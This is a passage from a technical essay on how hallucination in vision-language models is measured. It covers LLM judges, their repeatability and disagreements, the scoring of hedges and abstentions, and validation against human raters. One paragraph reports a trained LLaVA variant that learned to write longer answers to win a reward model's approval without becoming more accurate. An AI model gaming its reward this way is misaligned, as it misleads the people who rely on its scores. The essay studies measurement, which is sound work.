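The number of questions complicates this conclusion, because random errors average out over a longer test. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a test that is $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

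$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The formula predicts that HQH would have a repeat correlation of about 0.91 if it had only 96 questions, hardly better than MMHal-Bench's 0.88. With 1,000 questions, it predicts 0.99, well above GAVIE's 0.91. HQH's method therefore seems more reliable than GAVIE's, but most of HQH's advantage over MMHal-Bench probably comes from having more questions.

Different seeds also change the tested models' answers, so not all of the variation comes from the judge. AMBER's caption score uses no judge, and its repeat correlation was still only 0.94.

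A judge can also give highly consistent results and still often be wrong, so repeatability is no evidence of correctness. Jin and colleagues ran seven judges three times each on answers that experts had labelled. Each judge's average accuracy varied by less than a percentage point either way between runs, but the averages ranged from 73.7% to 89.8% across judges.

### Replacing the judge

In that study, the least accurate judge was Gemini-2.5-flash and the most accurate was Gemini-3-flash, a later generation of the same product line. The published precision and recall imply that about two thirds of the answers contained a hallucination, so a judge that always reported one would have been about 67% accurate. They also imply that Gemini-2.5-flash raised a false alarm on nearly half of the answers without hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Gemini-3-flash. Upgrading the judge could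 therefore considerably lower a model's measured hallucination rate, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues revised some expert labels after reading the judges' reasoning, which may have made the judges' measured accuracies slightly too high. Their final hallucination rates are averages across three judges, weighted by accuracy. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual judge, but it cannot remove a bias that all three share.

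Developers often have to change judges. *SHIELD* (2025), a method for reducing hallucination, could not use the original MMHal-Bench judge because OpenAI had deprecated that version of GPT-4. *SHIELD* graded both the unmodified model and its own with a newer version, so the two scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with older results. Three other papers also report an MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, each with a different judge. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* uses GPT-4o, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses GPT-4.1 mini, and Cui and colleagues use Qwen3.8-flash.

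Cui and colleagues say that published numbers are not directly comparable because earlier papers used different judges and scoring rules, so they regraded 11 earlier methods with one judge. But the methods ran on several base models, so their ranking does not show which method works best.

*ReWEIGH the Evidence* gives the details needed to repeat its grading. It names a dated version of the judge, sets the temperature to 0 to minimise randomness, and keeps the original prompt. It also states that unreadable verdicts get a grade of 0, which counts as a hallucination. Five unreadable verdicts out of 96 could raise the hallucination rate by up to 5.2 percentage points, so a paper that omits this rule leaves out something that can change the rate as much as the method it tests.

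### Three judges, three rankings

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much current judges can disagree when all of them see the image. For the study, eight models answered a newly collected set of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images, with written reasoning. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-max and Gemini-3-pro then judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

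To compare the judges, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Each judge was compared with the other two, using only the responses on which those two agreed. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for Qwen3-max and 0.57 for Gemini-3-pro. Gemini-3-pro matched the other two on 79% of these responses, but chance alone would give about 50%.

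Agreement within a panel does not make its verdicts correct, and on 100 responses that people had labelled, Qwen3-max's kappa was only 0.50. The disagreements also affected which models looked best. These are the shares of responses in which each judge found a hallucination:

| Model that answered | Gemini-3-pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
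| Gemini-2.5-pro | 45.3% | 55.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.9% | 64.2% | 58.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked worst of the eight models when Gemini-3-pro graded the answers and best when GPT-5.2 did. The paper's own method lowered the hallucination rate of a model called GeoZero by about 12 percentage points under GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max, but made almost no improvement under Gemini-3-pro. With only one of these judges, the paper could have reported either a clear success or a failure, depending on the judge.

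### Length, tone and family resemblance

A judge's grades may also depend on factors unrelated to the image. Judges are commonly suspected of favouring models from their own family, and the rates above allow a rough check. GPT-5.2 put GPT-4o 5.1 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-pro, whereas Gemini-3-pro put Gemini-2.5-pro ahead by a single response. Qwen3-max, which belongs to neither family, put GPT-4o ahead by a single response. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to score GPT-4o somewhat too high or Gemini-2.5-pro somewhat too low.

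However, GPT-5.2 may have detected real faults in Gemini-2.5-pro's reasoning, since it was stricter than the other judges about faulty reasoning in general and agreed best with the human labels. Qwen3-max showed no sign of favouring Qwen models, as it gave Qwen3-VL-4B the highest hallucination rate of all eight models. Similarly, the Qwen judge in Cui and colleagues' tests gave the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B a hallucination rate of 47.9% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 29.2% for InternVL3.5-8B, which is from another developer. These comparisons make a large and universal preference for models from the same developer unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

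Sun and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA to produce answers that a reward model, an automatic stand-in for human preferences, would score highly. GPT-4 graded the model on general quality and on MMHal-Bench. The general-quality grade rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but the MMHal-Bench mean stayed at 1.8. The researchers say the model had learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. When they also gave the reward model human descriptions of the image and made other changes, including a penalty for length, the MMHal-Bench mean rose to 2.1.

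This suggests that a judge asked to grade general quality can reward length where a judge given explicit instructions about hallucination does not. MMHal-Bench's mean score still favours informative answers by design, so a longer answer can legitimately earn a higher grade, but its hallucination rate does not reward informativeness.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a confident tone. Doing so would require the judge to grade two versions of each answer that make the same claims, one worded firmly and one plainly. Length can be tested the same way, by adding sentences that repeat what the answer has already said. Both tests require only access to the judge and a few dozen saved answers, and a change in the grades would show a bias.

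### What only a judge can grade

Despite these problems, a language-model judge is the only kind of metric that can handle the full range of errors in free text. Word matching finds objects that are mentioned but absent from the image, but only those on its list, and yes/no questions test only what the researcher thought to ask. A judge can detect that "sits" is wrong in caption A, or that an explanation contradicts the answer before it. Sun and colleagues chose open questions for MMHal-Bench partly because they had found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradict its detailed descriptions.

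In Yan and colleagues' tests, benchmarks that use open questions and a judge were also much less sensitive to rewording than POPE and AMBER's captions. Rewording the questions in MMHal-Bench changed the scores no more than rerunning the test did. This is partly because open questions don't encourage a habitual yes, and they limit the length of the answer more than a request for a description does.

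A judge can also give reasons for its verdicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required each verdict to name the type of hallucination and cite the visual evidence for it, or state that there was none. A reader who doubts a score can then check the judge's reasons against the image.

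## Deciding how to score omissions, hedges and refusals

A judge that explains its verdicts still needs a rule for answers that are neither clearly right nor wrong. For example, Caption C ends with "There may be a knife, but I cannot tell", but the kitchen has no knife. Depending on the metric, that sentence counts as a hallucination, half a hallucination or acceptable caution.

### One hedged knife, several verdicts

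A model gains nothing from hedging under CHAIR. Caption C would get the same 20% if it stated flatly that there is a knife, and leaving the sentence out would lower the rate to zero.

Suppose the model gives the same reply to the question "Is there a knife in the image?" A script that looks for the words "yes" and "no" finds neither and has to discard the reply or count it as wrong. A cruder script that searches for letters instead of whole words finds "no" inside "cannot" and marks the reply correct. A script that compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" records whichever is higher, even if the split is 51 to 49.

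Judges differ more because each follows its own instructions. *ALOHa* does not penalize hedged objects. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It tests nine open models on 800 generated images, such as a badge with an illegible name or a clock that shows no valid time. A judge rates each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention), and a rating of 3 or more counts as a hallucination. The instructions give "maybe it says John" a 3, so even a hedged guess counts. The judge is not given the image, so it rates only how strongly the model commits to an answer.

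Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose a more lenient rule in *PVFH-Bench*. For example, they ask where the magazine is in a photograph that shows only a newspaper. Their judge accepts a reply that recognises the magazine's absence or otherwise avoids accepting the false premise, so an evasive answer can get full marks.

Jiang and colleagues also report a rate based on fixed rules, without a judge. An invented name on a badge counts as a hallucination, but a legible word such as "POLICE" does not, because each image has a list of the words that really appear in it. For the unreadable clocks, any stated time counts. For absent objects, "PRESENT" counts, and so does "PRESENT/ABSENT", because it includes a positive claim. A model that repeats both options because it cannot decide therefore gets the same mark as one that confidently reports the object. The researchers' own audit found that 717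 of the 800 images strictly met the design, so a few of the remaining images may contain something a model could legitimately read.

Since these images are meant never to contain the requested information, a model that refused every question would get a perfect hallucination rate of 0%.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing raises the expected score even at 1% confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps to explain why hallucination persists, since most popular benchmarks score this way and developers select models by the results. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without images, OpenAI's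 o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the answers wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

A penalty of $k$ points for a wrong answer changes the incentive. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Abstaining still scores 0. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the penalty decides whether it should speak:

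| Penalty $k$ | Answering pays above | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This is a slip, because the paper's formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a 67% threshold.

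A hallucination rate has the opposite bias to accuracy because it favors abstaining. If the score is the share of questions that a model answers falsely, an answer with probability $p$ of being right adds an expected error of $1-p$, while an abstention adds nothing. The model therefore does best to abstain unless it is certain. The two metrics are opposite ends of a scale set by $k$, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. Accuracy is the case $k=0$, and as $k$ grows, right answers matter less until only errors count.

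The penalty rule is much older than these models. Exams such as the American SAT once deducted marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues call error penalties a classic approach. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to questions about images in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*. They credit an "effectiveness function" from earlier research on classifiers that can decline to classify. Its creators had suggested a negative score for abstaining, but Whitehead and colleagues set it to zero so that a model abstaining exactly when it would be wrong scores the same as its ordinary accuracy.

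Their results show how much a strict limit on errors can reduce the share of questions a model answers. The best models of the time answered over 70% of the questions correctly. When the researchers allowed errors in only 1% of the answers given, a model that used its own probabilities to decide when to abstain could answer 6.8% of the questions. A separately trained component that predicted whether each answer was right raised this to 15.6%.

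*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the rule and notes that it provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models from 2025 often did not know this. They stated the scoring rule in each SimpleQA question and tried several penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

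### Whether to tell the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, because whether a model should guess or abstain depends on whether the scoring rewards guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from retrieved documents, instead applies a penalty of 4 without telling the products, to measure how often they abstain by default.

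Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers and withholding it are both reasonable designs, but they measure different things. Stating the penalty tests whether the model can adjust to it, while leaving it unstated tests whether the model's default behavior suits a user who wants answers only at 80% confidence or more. A table should not mix the two kinds of score, because a model that was told the penalty has an unfair advantage over one that was not.

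Another approach is to label which questions have an answer. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) gives credit for right answers, and for abstentions where the labels mark abstaining as correct. Wrong answers and needless abstentions both score zero. A model can't get a perfect score by always answering or always abstaining. But if a question clearly has an answer, a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention, so the scoring still rewards guessing.

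Paired questions prevent a model from scoring well by always answering or always abstaining. MM-UPD, a benchmark used in *Dr. No* (2026), pairs a solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version, such as one without the correct option. Its dual accuracy metric gives credit only if the model answers the first and abstains on the second, so either habit scores zero.

The question format can still give the model a hint. *Dr. No* also uses UNK-VQA, in which "Unanswerable" is one of the options. *From Knowing to Abstaining* objects that such benchmarks test whether a model recognises a missing answer when prompted, not whether it would abstain on its own. It also describes a benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the image correctly predicted whether a question was answerable over 99% of the time.

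If a benchmark doesn't label which questions are answerable, accuracy scoring counts every cautious reply as wrong. In their study of photographs that trick the eye, Zhao and colleagues report that models tended to give "safe responses" to hard questions, which lowered their scores. The penalty was fair here because the researchers had kept only questions with a definite answer, but the same reply would be correct for a question about what is written on an illegible badge.

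### Recognising an abstention

Even a good scoring rule gives wrong results if the software mistakes an abstention for an answer. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that answer questions about the text, tables and images in scientific papers. Its software gives each reply the label of the most similar example in a small set that people had labelled as statements or abstentions. Only replies labelled as statements can count as hallucinations, and they do if they lack any phrase that the correct answer requires.

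The classifier did not recognise "the provided excerpt does not contain" as the start of an abstention. This wording appeared twice among the 48 replies a reviewer checked, and both times the classifier treated the abstention as a statement. Both replies came from a setup that gave the models only the papers' text, where abstention was most warranted. Hildebrand and colleagues have since added to the classifier's examples. They also note that it does not separate abstentions for lack of evidence from refusals on safety grounds.

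Their rule can also count an omission as a hallucination. If a question asks for the three additive primary colours and a model replies "red and green", the reply contains nothing false, but it counts as a hallucination because it is a statement without the required word "blue".

The text-only setup also shows that accuracy alone can make two models look equal when their hallucination rates differ. On questions about images, which the models couldn't see in this setup, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B both had a correctness score of 7%, but their hallucination rates were 36% and 86%. The larger model apparently abstained on more than half of the questions, which was the right response. The percentages imply only about 14 questions, so the exact rates mean little.

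### Labels that nobody can read

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that description quality and caution do not always go together. It presents SciFigBench, which contains 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 scientific papers. The researchers tested eight models and used GPT-4o as the judge.

One test used 228 charts, each with one label blurred. GPT-4o proposed which label to hide, and people confirmed that nothing else in the chart revealed it. Each model was then asked about the label, with no warning that anything was wrong with the image. The judge separately recorded whether the model reported a problem and whether it gave a specific answer. A reply such as "The label is obscured but appears to be X" counts as both.

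Another test used 750 questions about charts, each containing a trap. A question could assume that the chart had an element it lacked, rely on a number that was 20 to 30% off, or ask for information the chart could not provide. A reply earned 1 point for resisting the trap, 0.5 for hedging, and 0 for accepting the premise or inventing an answer.

The two models that described charts best behaved very differently:

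| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Description score (out of 100) | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| Admitted that the label was unreadable, when asked about it | 8% | 71% |
| Admitted it in a general description | 23% | 59% |
| Score on trap questions (out of 1) | 0.81 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer about the unreadable label in 96% of cases. In one chart, the hidden label was "Academic Funding" and the model answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. It admitted the problem in 8% of cases, so at least 4% of its replies must have both admitted the problem and offered an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted the problem 71% of the time according to the paper's text and main results, although one figure caption gives 90%. No other model did so more than 19% of the time.

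The description score could not have revealed this habit, because the judge works through a checklist and gives 5 penalty points for an important item whether it is missing or wrong. A model with a probability $p$ of getting the item right has an expected penalty of $5(1-p)$ if it guesses and 5 if it stays silent. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever $p > 0$, as it is under plain accuracy. On descriptions of the charts with an unrecoverable label, the order reversed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 84.6 and GPT-5.2 scoring 81.7.

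The prompts may explain part of the contrast between the tests. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on trap questions, which the chart could not answer, but it rarely flagged blurred labels as unreadable. The prompt for the trap questions included an instruction to say so clearly if something was not in the figure, and the questions about blurred labels did not have it.

An average score on the trap questions also needs careful interpretation. A model that hedges on every question gets 0.5, and so does a model that rejects half of the false premises and accepts the rest, but the second would mislead its users far more often. Because every trap question has a false premise, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, although it would fail the ordinary reasoning questions.

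Oamen and colleagues did not want models to abstain whenever a label was blurred. For 215 of the 250 charts, they also made a version with a hidden label that a reader could infer from its surroundings, such as the pattern of numbers along an axis. When models answered these questions, 14 to 66% of their answers were right, compared with 5 to 14% for labels that could not be recovered. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, and its answers would earn an average of 0.32 points each if a wrong answer lost 1 point, but would lose an average of 0.36 if a wrong answer lost 3. Whether those inferences were worth making depends on how much harm a wrong one does.

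One part of the benchmark does not penalize omissions. Models described charts whose captions contained two or three false claims, and the score was the share of those claims on which the description matched the image instead of the caption. The calculation excludes any claim that the description does not address, so a model that corrected one false claim and ignored two others would score 100%.

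### Which omissions matter

Recall captures omissions but counts every labelled object equally. Suppose a street photograph has five labelled objects (a pedestrian in the road, a car, a traffic light, and a chair and a cup outside a café). A caption that leaves out only the pedestrian has a recall of 80%, the same as one that leaves out only the cup.

Weights can express the difference. If $w_i$ is the importance of object $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the caption names it and 0 otherwise, then

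$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the pedestrian has a weight of 10 and the other objects have a weight of 1 each, leaving out the cup lowers recall only to 93%, while leaving out the pedestrian lowers it to 29%. These weights suit a driver, but someone looking for a place to sit would care more about the chair.

This dependence on the user is the main argument against weighting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* grants that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In an example from the later version by Kalai and colleagues, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. For wrong answers, they propose stating a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. That is harder for omissions, because a single threshold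 does not specify which of the many things in a picture matter.

Weights can also decide which model wins. SciFigBench gives errors and omissions the same weights, 5 points for major ones and 2 for minor ones. These are the average penalties per chart for two of its models, without the tiny penalties for unclear writing:

| Model | Errors | Omissions | Total | Total if omissions counted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
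| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.98 | 1.88 | 8.86 | 7.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.99 | 3.16 | 9.15 | 7.57 |

Llama 4 Maverick is slightly ahead with the published weights, but it would fall behind if an omission counted for less than about 77% as much as an error. The omission penalties are also less reliable than the error penalties, because the judge flagged many omissions that human annotators did not. GPT-5.2 has lower average penalties than Gemini 3.1 Pro for both errors (3.32 against 4.02) and omissions (0.74 against 0.78), so changing the weights could not reverse their order.

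A researcher who sets the weights after seeing the results could choose ones that rank a particular model first. But equal weights are a choice too, and few people would agree that leaving out a cup matters as much as leaving out a pedestrian. The objection is strongest when a paper reports only a weighted total. If the paper also reports how many answers were right, wrong, hedged or withheld, and which items the captions left out, readers can apply weights that fit their own use.

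The request can largely determine which omissions matter. An answer to "Is it safe to cross?" must mention a pedestrian and can ignore a cup, but "Describe this image" leaves the cup's importance open. Counting missed hazards separately is safer than giving them a large weight, because in a weighted average a model can still offset a missed pedestrian by naming enough minor objects.

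## Testing a metric against human raters

A benchmark's software may apply its rules for hedges, omissions and refusals differently than a person would. The most direct way to check is to have people label a sample of the same answers and compare their labels with the metric's. Many papers now report this comparison, often as a single figure such as "97% agreement". An excellent metric can reach that figure, but so can one that detects no hallucinations if they are rare in the sample.

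### Labelling a sample by hand

A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw answers at random from every model in the comparison, including answers that the metric passed.
2. Write down what counts as a hallucination, with rules for hedged claims and reasonable guesses.
3. Have at least two people label each answer against the image, without seeing the metric's verdict or the model's name.
4. Measure how well these people agree before they discuss their differences, then settle on one final label for each answer.
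5. Compare the metric with the final labels answer by answer, and then compare the hallucination rates that the two give for each model.

Random sampling matters because a sample chosen for another purpose can make a metric look better or worse than it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge descriptions of partly hidden UK traffic signs. It graded each description from 0 to 10 and also gave a strict yes or no on whether the description meant the same as a reference. Of the 49 descriptions they labelled by hand, they picked 12 because the strict judge had rejected them despite a grade above 7. Such descriptions made up at least 24% of the hand-labelled sample but only 8% of the full set of 4,680, so the strict judge probably agrees with people more often than the sample suggests.

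Long answers need to be labeled in smaller pieces, since a single label for a whole paragraph doesn't show how many errors it contains. In their test of FaithScore, Jing and colleagues had annotators carry out the metric's three steps by hand, ending with a separate check of each atomic claim. To save time, they gave the annotators an editable list of claims that ChatGPT had already extracted. This shortcut can exaggerate the agreement between the metric and the annotators, because people who start from the metric's own output may accept a questionable way of splitting the answer into claims that they would not have chosen themselves.

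### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that 10 of 100 answers contain a hallucination and a judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers but has found no errors. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance, reveals the problem. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, depends on how often each side reports a hallucination. If people report one in a share $h$ of the answers and the judge in a share $j$, it is

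$$p_e = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$$

Here $h$ is 0.1 and $j$ is 0, so $p_e$ is 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, and κ is 0.

Two other judges could have the same 90% agreement on these answers:

| Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Agreement | κ | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90% | 0.62 | 20% |

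The judge with the highest κ reports twice the hallucination rate that human raters found. The judge in the middle row matches the human rate exactly, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out. A study should therefore report both kinds of error as well as κ.

The same problem occurs in reverse when hallucinations are very common. *HalluCXR*, the benchmark of chest X-ray answers, used a Gemini model as its judge and compared it with human labels on 210 answers. The judge's F1 was 0.907, but its κ was only 0.150. It flagged 205 of the 210 answers, including 34 of the 38 that people considered free of hallucinations. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.90.

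The paper calls the low κ an artifact of the base rate (the share of answers that contain a hallucination) and uses F1 as its main measure. The base rate does lower κ here, and 38 clean answers are too few for a precise estimate. But wrongly flagging nine out of ten clean answers is a serious fault at any base rate, and one that F1 does not show.

A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with Gemini on 97.4% of 2,158 answers, but their κ was only 0.515 because both flagged almost every answer, so chance alone would produce about 95% agreement. A keyword search for 12 medical findings, which accounted for negations such as "no evidence of", reached a κ of 0.870 against human labels on 250 answers. On this task, which has a short list of possible findings, the keyword search matched human labels far better than the language model did.

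### Agreement on which models are better

A metric can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly. Yan and colleagues tested this with their check of criterion validity, in which they correlated each benchmark's scores for 20 versions of older open models with human ratings of a sample of the answers. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the sample size:

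| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| HQH | Open questions | 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| AMBER | Yes/no questions | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.79 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions | 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.90 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.86 |

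The intervals treat the 20 versions as independent, although several are variants of the same model, so the true uncertainty is larger. The order of the bottom three could easily be due to chance.

The people in this study rated the answers that models gave to POPE's own questions, so POPE's 0.96 shows that the software scores those answers almost as a person would. It doesn't show that a model with a good POPE score makes few errors in free text. Testing that would require human ratings of the same models' descriptions. A model's error rates on questions and in descriptions can differ widely. In one experiment, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to questions about 81% of absent objects but named only 9% of them in its descriptions.

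The caption metrics do worse because they count only objects, while people marked every kind of error. When OpenCHAIR's creators compared it with people judging the same objects, its balanced accuracy was at least 0.93. OpenCHAIR is therefore fairly good at judging objects, but its score is a weak guide to whether a whole caption is accurate.

Yan and colleagues attribute the lower figures for GAVIE and MMHal-Bench to language models having difficulty grading degrees of hallucination. But part of the gap may arise because the human and automated ratings measure different things. The human annotators gave each answer a yes or no, while MMHal-Bench also gives higher grades to informative answers. In HQH, which Yan and colleagues designed themselves, the judge answers nearly the same question as their annotators did, which probably helped HQH score well.

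A ranking of only a few models is weak evidence of agreement. Oamen and colleagues validated the GPT-4o judge for their chart benchmark, SciFigBench, on descriptions by four models. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the human raters' was 0.80. With four models, this means the judge and the raters ranked two adjacent models in the opposite order, although the paper says that the judge's errors do not alter the ranking. A random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six. On the 120 individual descriptions, the rank correlation was 0.58.

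### Short answers and long descriptions

Judges do best on short answers or narrow questions, usually with a reference to compare against. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models medical questions about images and had them set out what they saw, what medical knowledge applied and how they reached the answer. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, compared each part with a reference. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the 7,031 questions. Depending on the part, κ was 0.79 to 0.87 between the judge and the evaluators, a little below the 0.82 to 0.92 between the two evaluators.

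In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label answers to 10,000 questions, two thirds of them yes/no. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of a sample of 200. Wang, Cui and colleagues checked the judge for PVFH-Bench, a benchmark with questions about objects that are not in the picture, and found 95.5% agreement on 200 answers.

The less favourable results include the strict traffic-sign judge, the chest X-ray judge and the chart judge. An older example is HaELM, a language model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained in 2023 to judge image descriptions using MSCOCO's captions. HaELM agreed with people on 61% of the descriptions and ChatGPT on 64%, so their claim that it reached about 95% of ChatGPT's performance is true, but a script that passed every description would have agreed on 53%.

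| What the judge assessed | Answers people labelled | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, part by part | About 700 | 90 to 94% | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Mixed questions, mostly yes/no | 200 | 97% | Not reported |
| Questions about objects, half with a false premise | 200 | 95.5% | Not reported |
| Meaning of traffic signs, strict match | 49 | 65% | 0.38 |
| Any hallucination in a chest X-ray answer | 210 | 83% | 0.15 |
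| Invented content in chart descriptions | 120 | 76% | 0.08 |
| Any hallucination in a photo description (HaELM) | 300 | 61% | 0.20 |

The last two κ values are calculated from published counts and accuracies.

A judge checking a short answer against a good reference has one comparison to make, but in a long description it has to find the false claim among many. The reference may not help. For example, MSCOCO's five short captions leave out most of what a paragraph might mention. HaELM was also trained on descriptions into which ChatGPT had inserted obvious errors, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues think it failed to recognise the different mistakes that real models make.

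The chart judge missed most invented content even though it graded more strictly than people did. Human annotators found invented content in 30 of the 120 descriptions. GPT-4o reported it in three, only two of which were among the 30, so it found 7% of the cases. Oamen and colleagues explain that it accepted plausible inventions as valid. Yet its scores averaged 15 points lower than people's on a 100-point scale, largely because it penalised supposed omissions. For instance, it reported a missing chart purpose in 79 descriptions, while people reported one in only a single description.

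The judge did better on concrete details, finding 47 of the 55 descriptions in which people saw a wrong number. It flagged some accuracy error in 118 of the 120 descriptions, including all 90 in which people had found one. Because it flagged nearly every description, catching all 90 is weak evidence that it can detect such errors.

The judge scored GPT-5.2's descriptions in the validation sample 25.6 points lower than people did. People cannot give more than 100, so the judge's average for GPT-5.2 in this sample was at most 74.4, compared with 91.6 on the full benchmark. Either the sample was much harder than the benchmark or the judge scored it differently, so it is unclear how well the validation applies to the published scores.

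The traffic-sign study shows that the wording of the judge's task can matter as much as the length of the answer. GPT-4o's grades from 0 to 10 correlated at 0.81 with a person's grades, but its strict verdicts on the same 49 answers had a κ of 0.38. In all 17 disagreements, the person accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. In one case, the reference said that drivers must slow down enough to be able to stop immediately, while the model wrote that drivers should reduce speed and proceed with caution. A person might accept this as the same everyday advice, but it leaves out the requirement to be able to stop immediately. The person and the judge applied different standards for how exact a match had to be, and a more detailed rule could have settled that in advance.

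The favourable figures also need some caution. In the medical study, the evaluators agreed on 91.0% of the labels for reasoning errors, with a κ of 0.820. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, so at least one evaluator must have marked about half of the cases as errors. Across the whole benchmark, the 11 models' average rate of reasoning errors was only about 10%. If the judge missed errors at the same rate as it wrongly flagged correct cases, its κ for reasoning errors would fall from 0.81 to about 0.6 at a 10% error rate. The κ between the evaluators would also fall, so the judge might still be nearly as good as a person, but both would be less dependable than the published values suggest.

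The judge flagged hallucinations in about 11% of answers to the mixed questions. If the sample of 200 had a similar share, 97% agreement would correspond to a κ of roughly 0.84, which is good. But the sample would contain only about 22 hallucinations, and the judge's labels differed from the human labels on six answers. If all six were missed hallucinations, the judge would have missed more than a quarter of the hallucinations in the sample. This is a real possibility because Kogilathota and colleagues used lenient criteria to keep false alarms low.

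### When a judge misses more of one model's errors

High average agreement does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose models A and B both hallucinate in 20% of their answers. The judge raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean answers from each. It catches 90% of A's hallucinations but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's are more plausible. If $\theta$ is a model's true hallucination rate, $s$ the share of its hallucinations that the judge catches and $a$ the share of its clean answers that the judge wrongly flags, the measured rate is

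$$m = s\theta + a(1-\theta)$$

| | True rate | Caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 90% | 5% | 18% + 4% = 22% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 5% | 12% + 4% = 16% |

Model B appears to hallucinate over a quarter less than model A, although they are equally accurate. A larger test would not correct this error, and with 1,000 answers from each model, the difference would be statistically significant.

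HaELM's results contain a real case. The published accuracies imply that people labelled 100 descriptions from each of three models, and they allow a reconstruction of the rates that each judge would have reported:

| Model | Hallucination rate according to people | According to HaELM | According to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 37% | 38% | 58% |
| LLaVA | 39% | 14% | 30% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 51% | 72% |

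Human raters found mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA about equally unreliable, but both automated judges rated LLaVA far more reliable. HaELM caught 26% of LLaVA's hallucinated descriptions and 58% of MiniGPT-4's. Its estimated hallucination rate for mPLUG-Owl is almost exactly right, but only because the 21 hallucinated descriptions it missed were offset by 22 clean ones it wrongly flagged.

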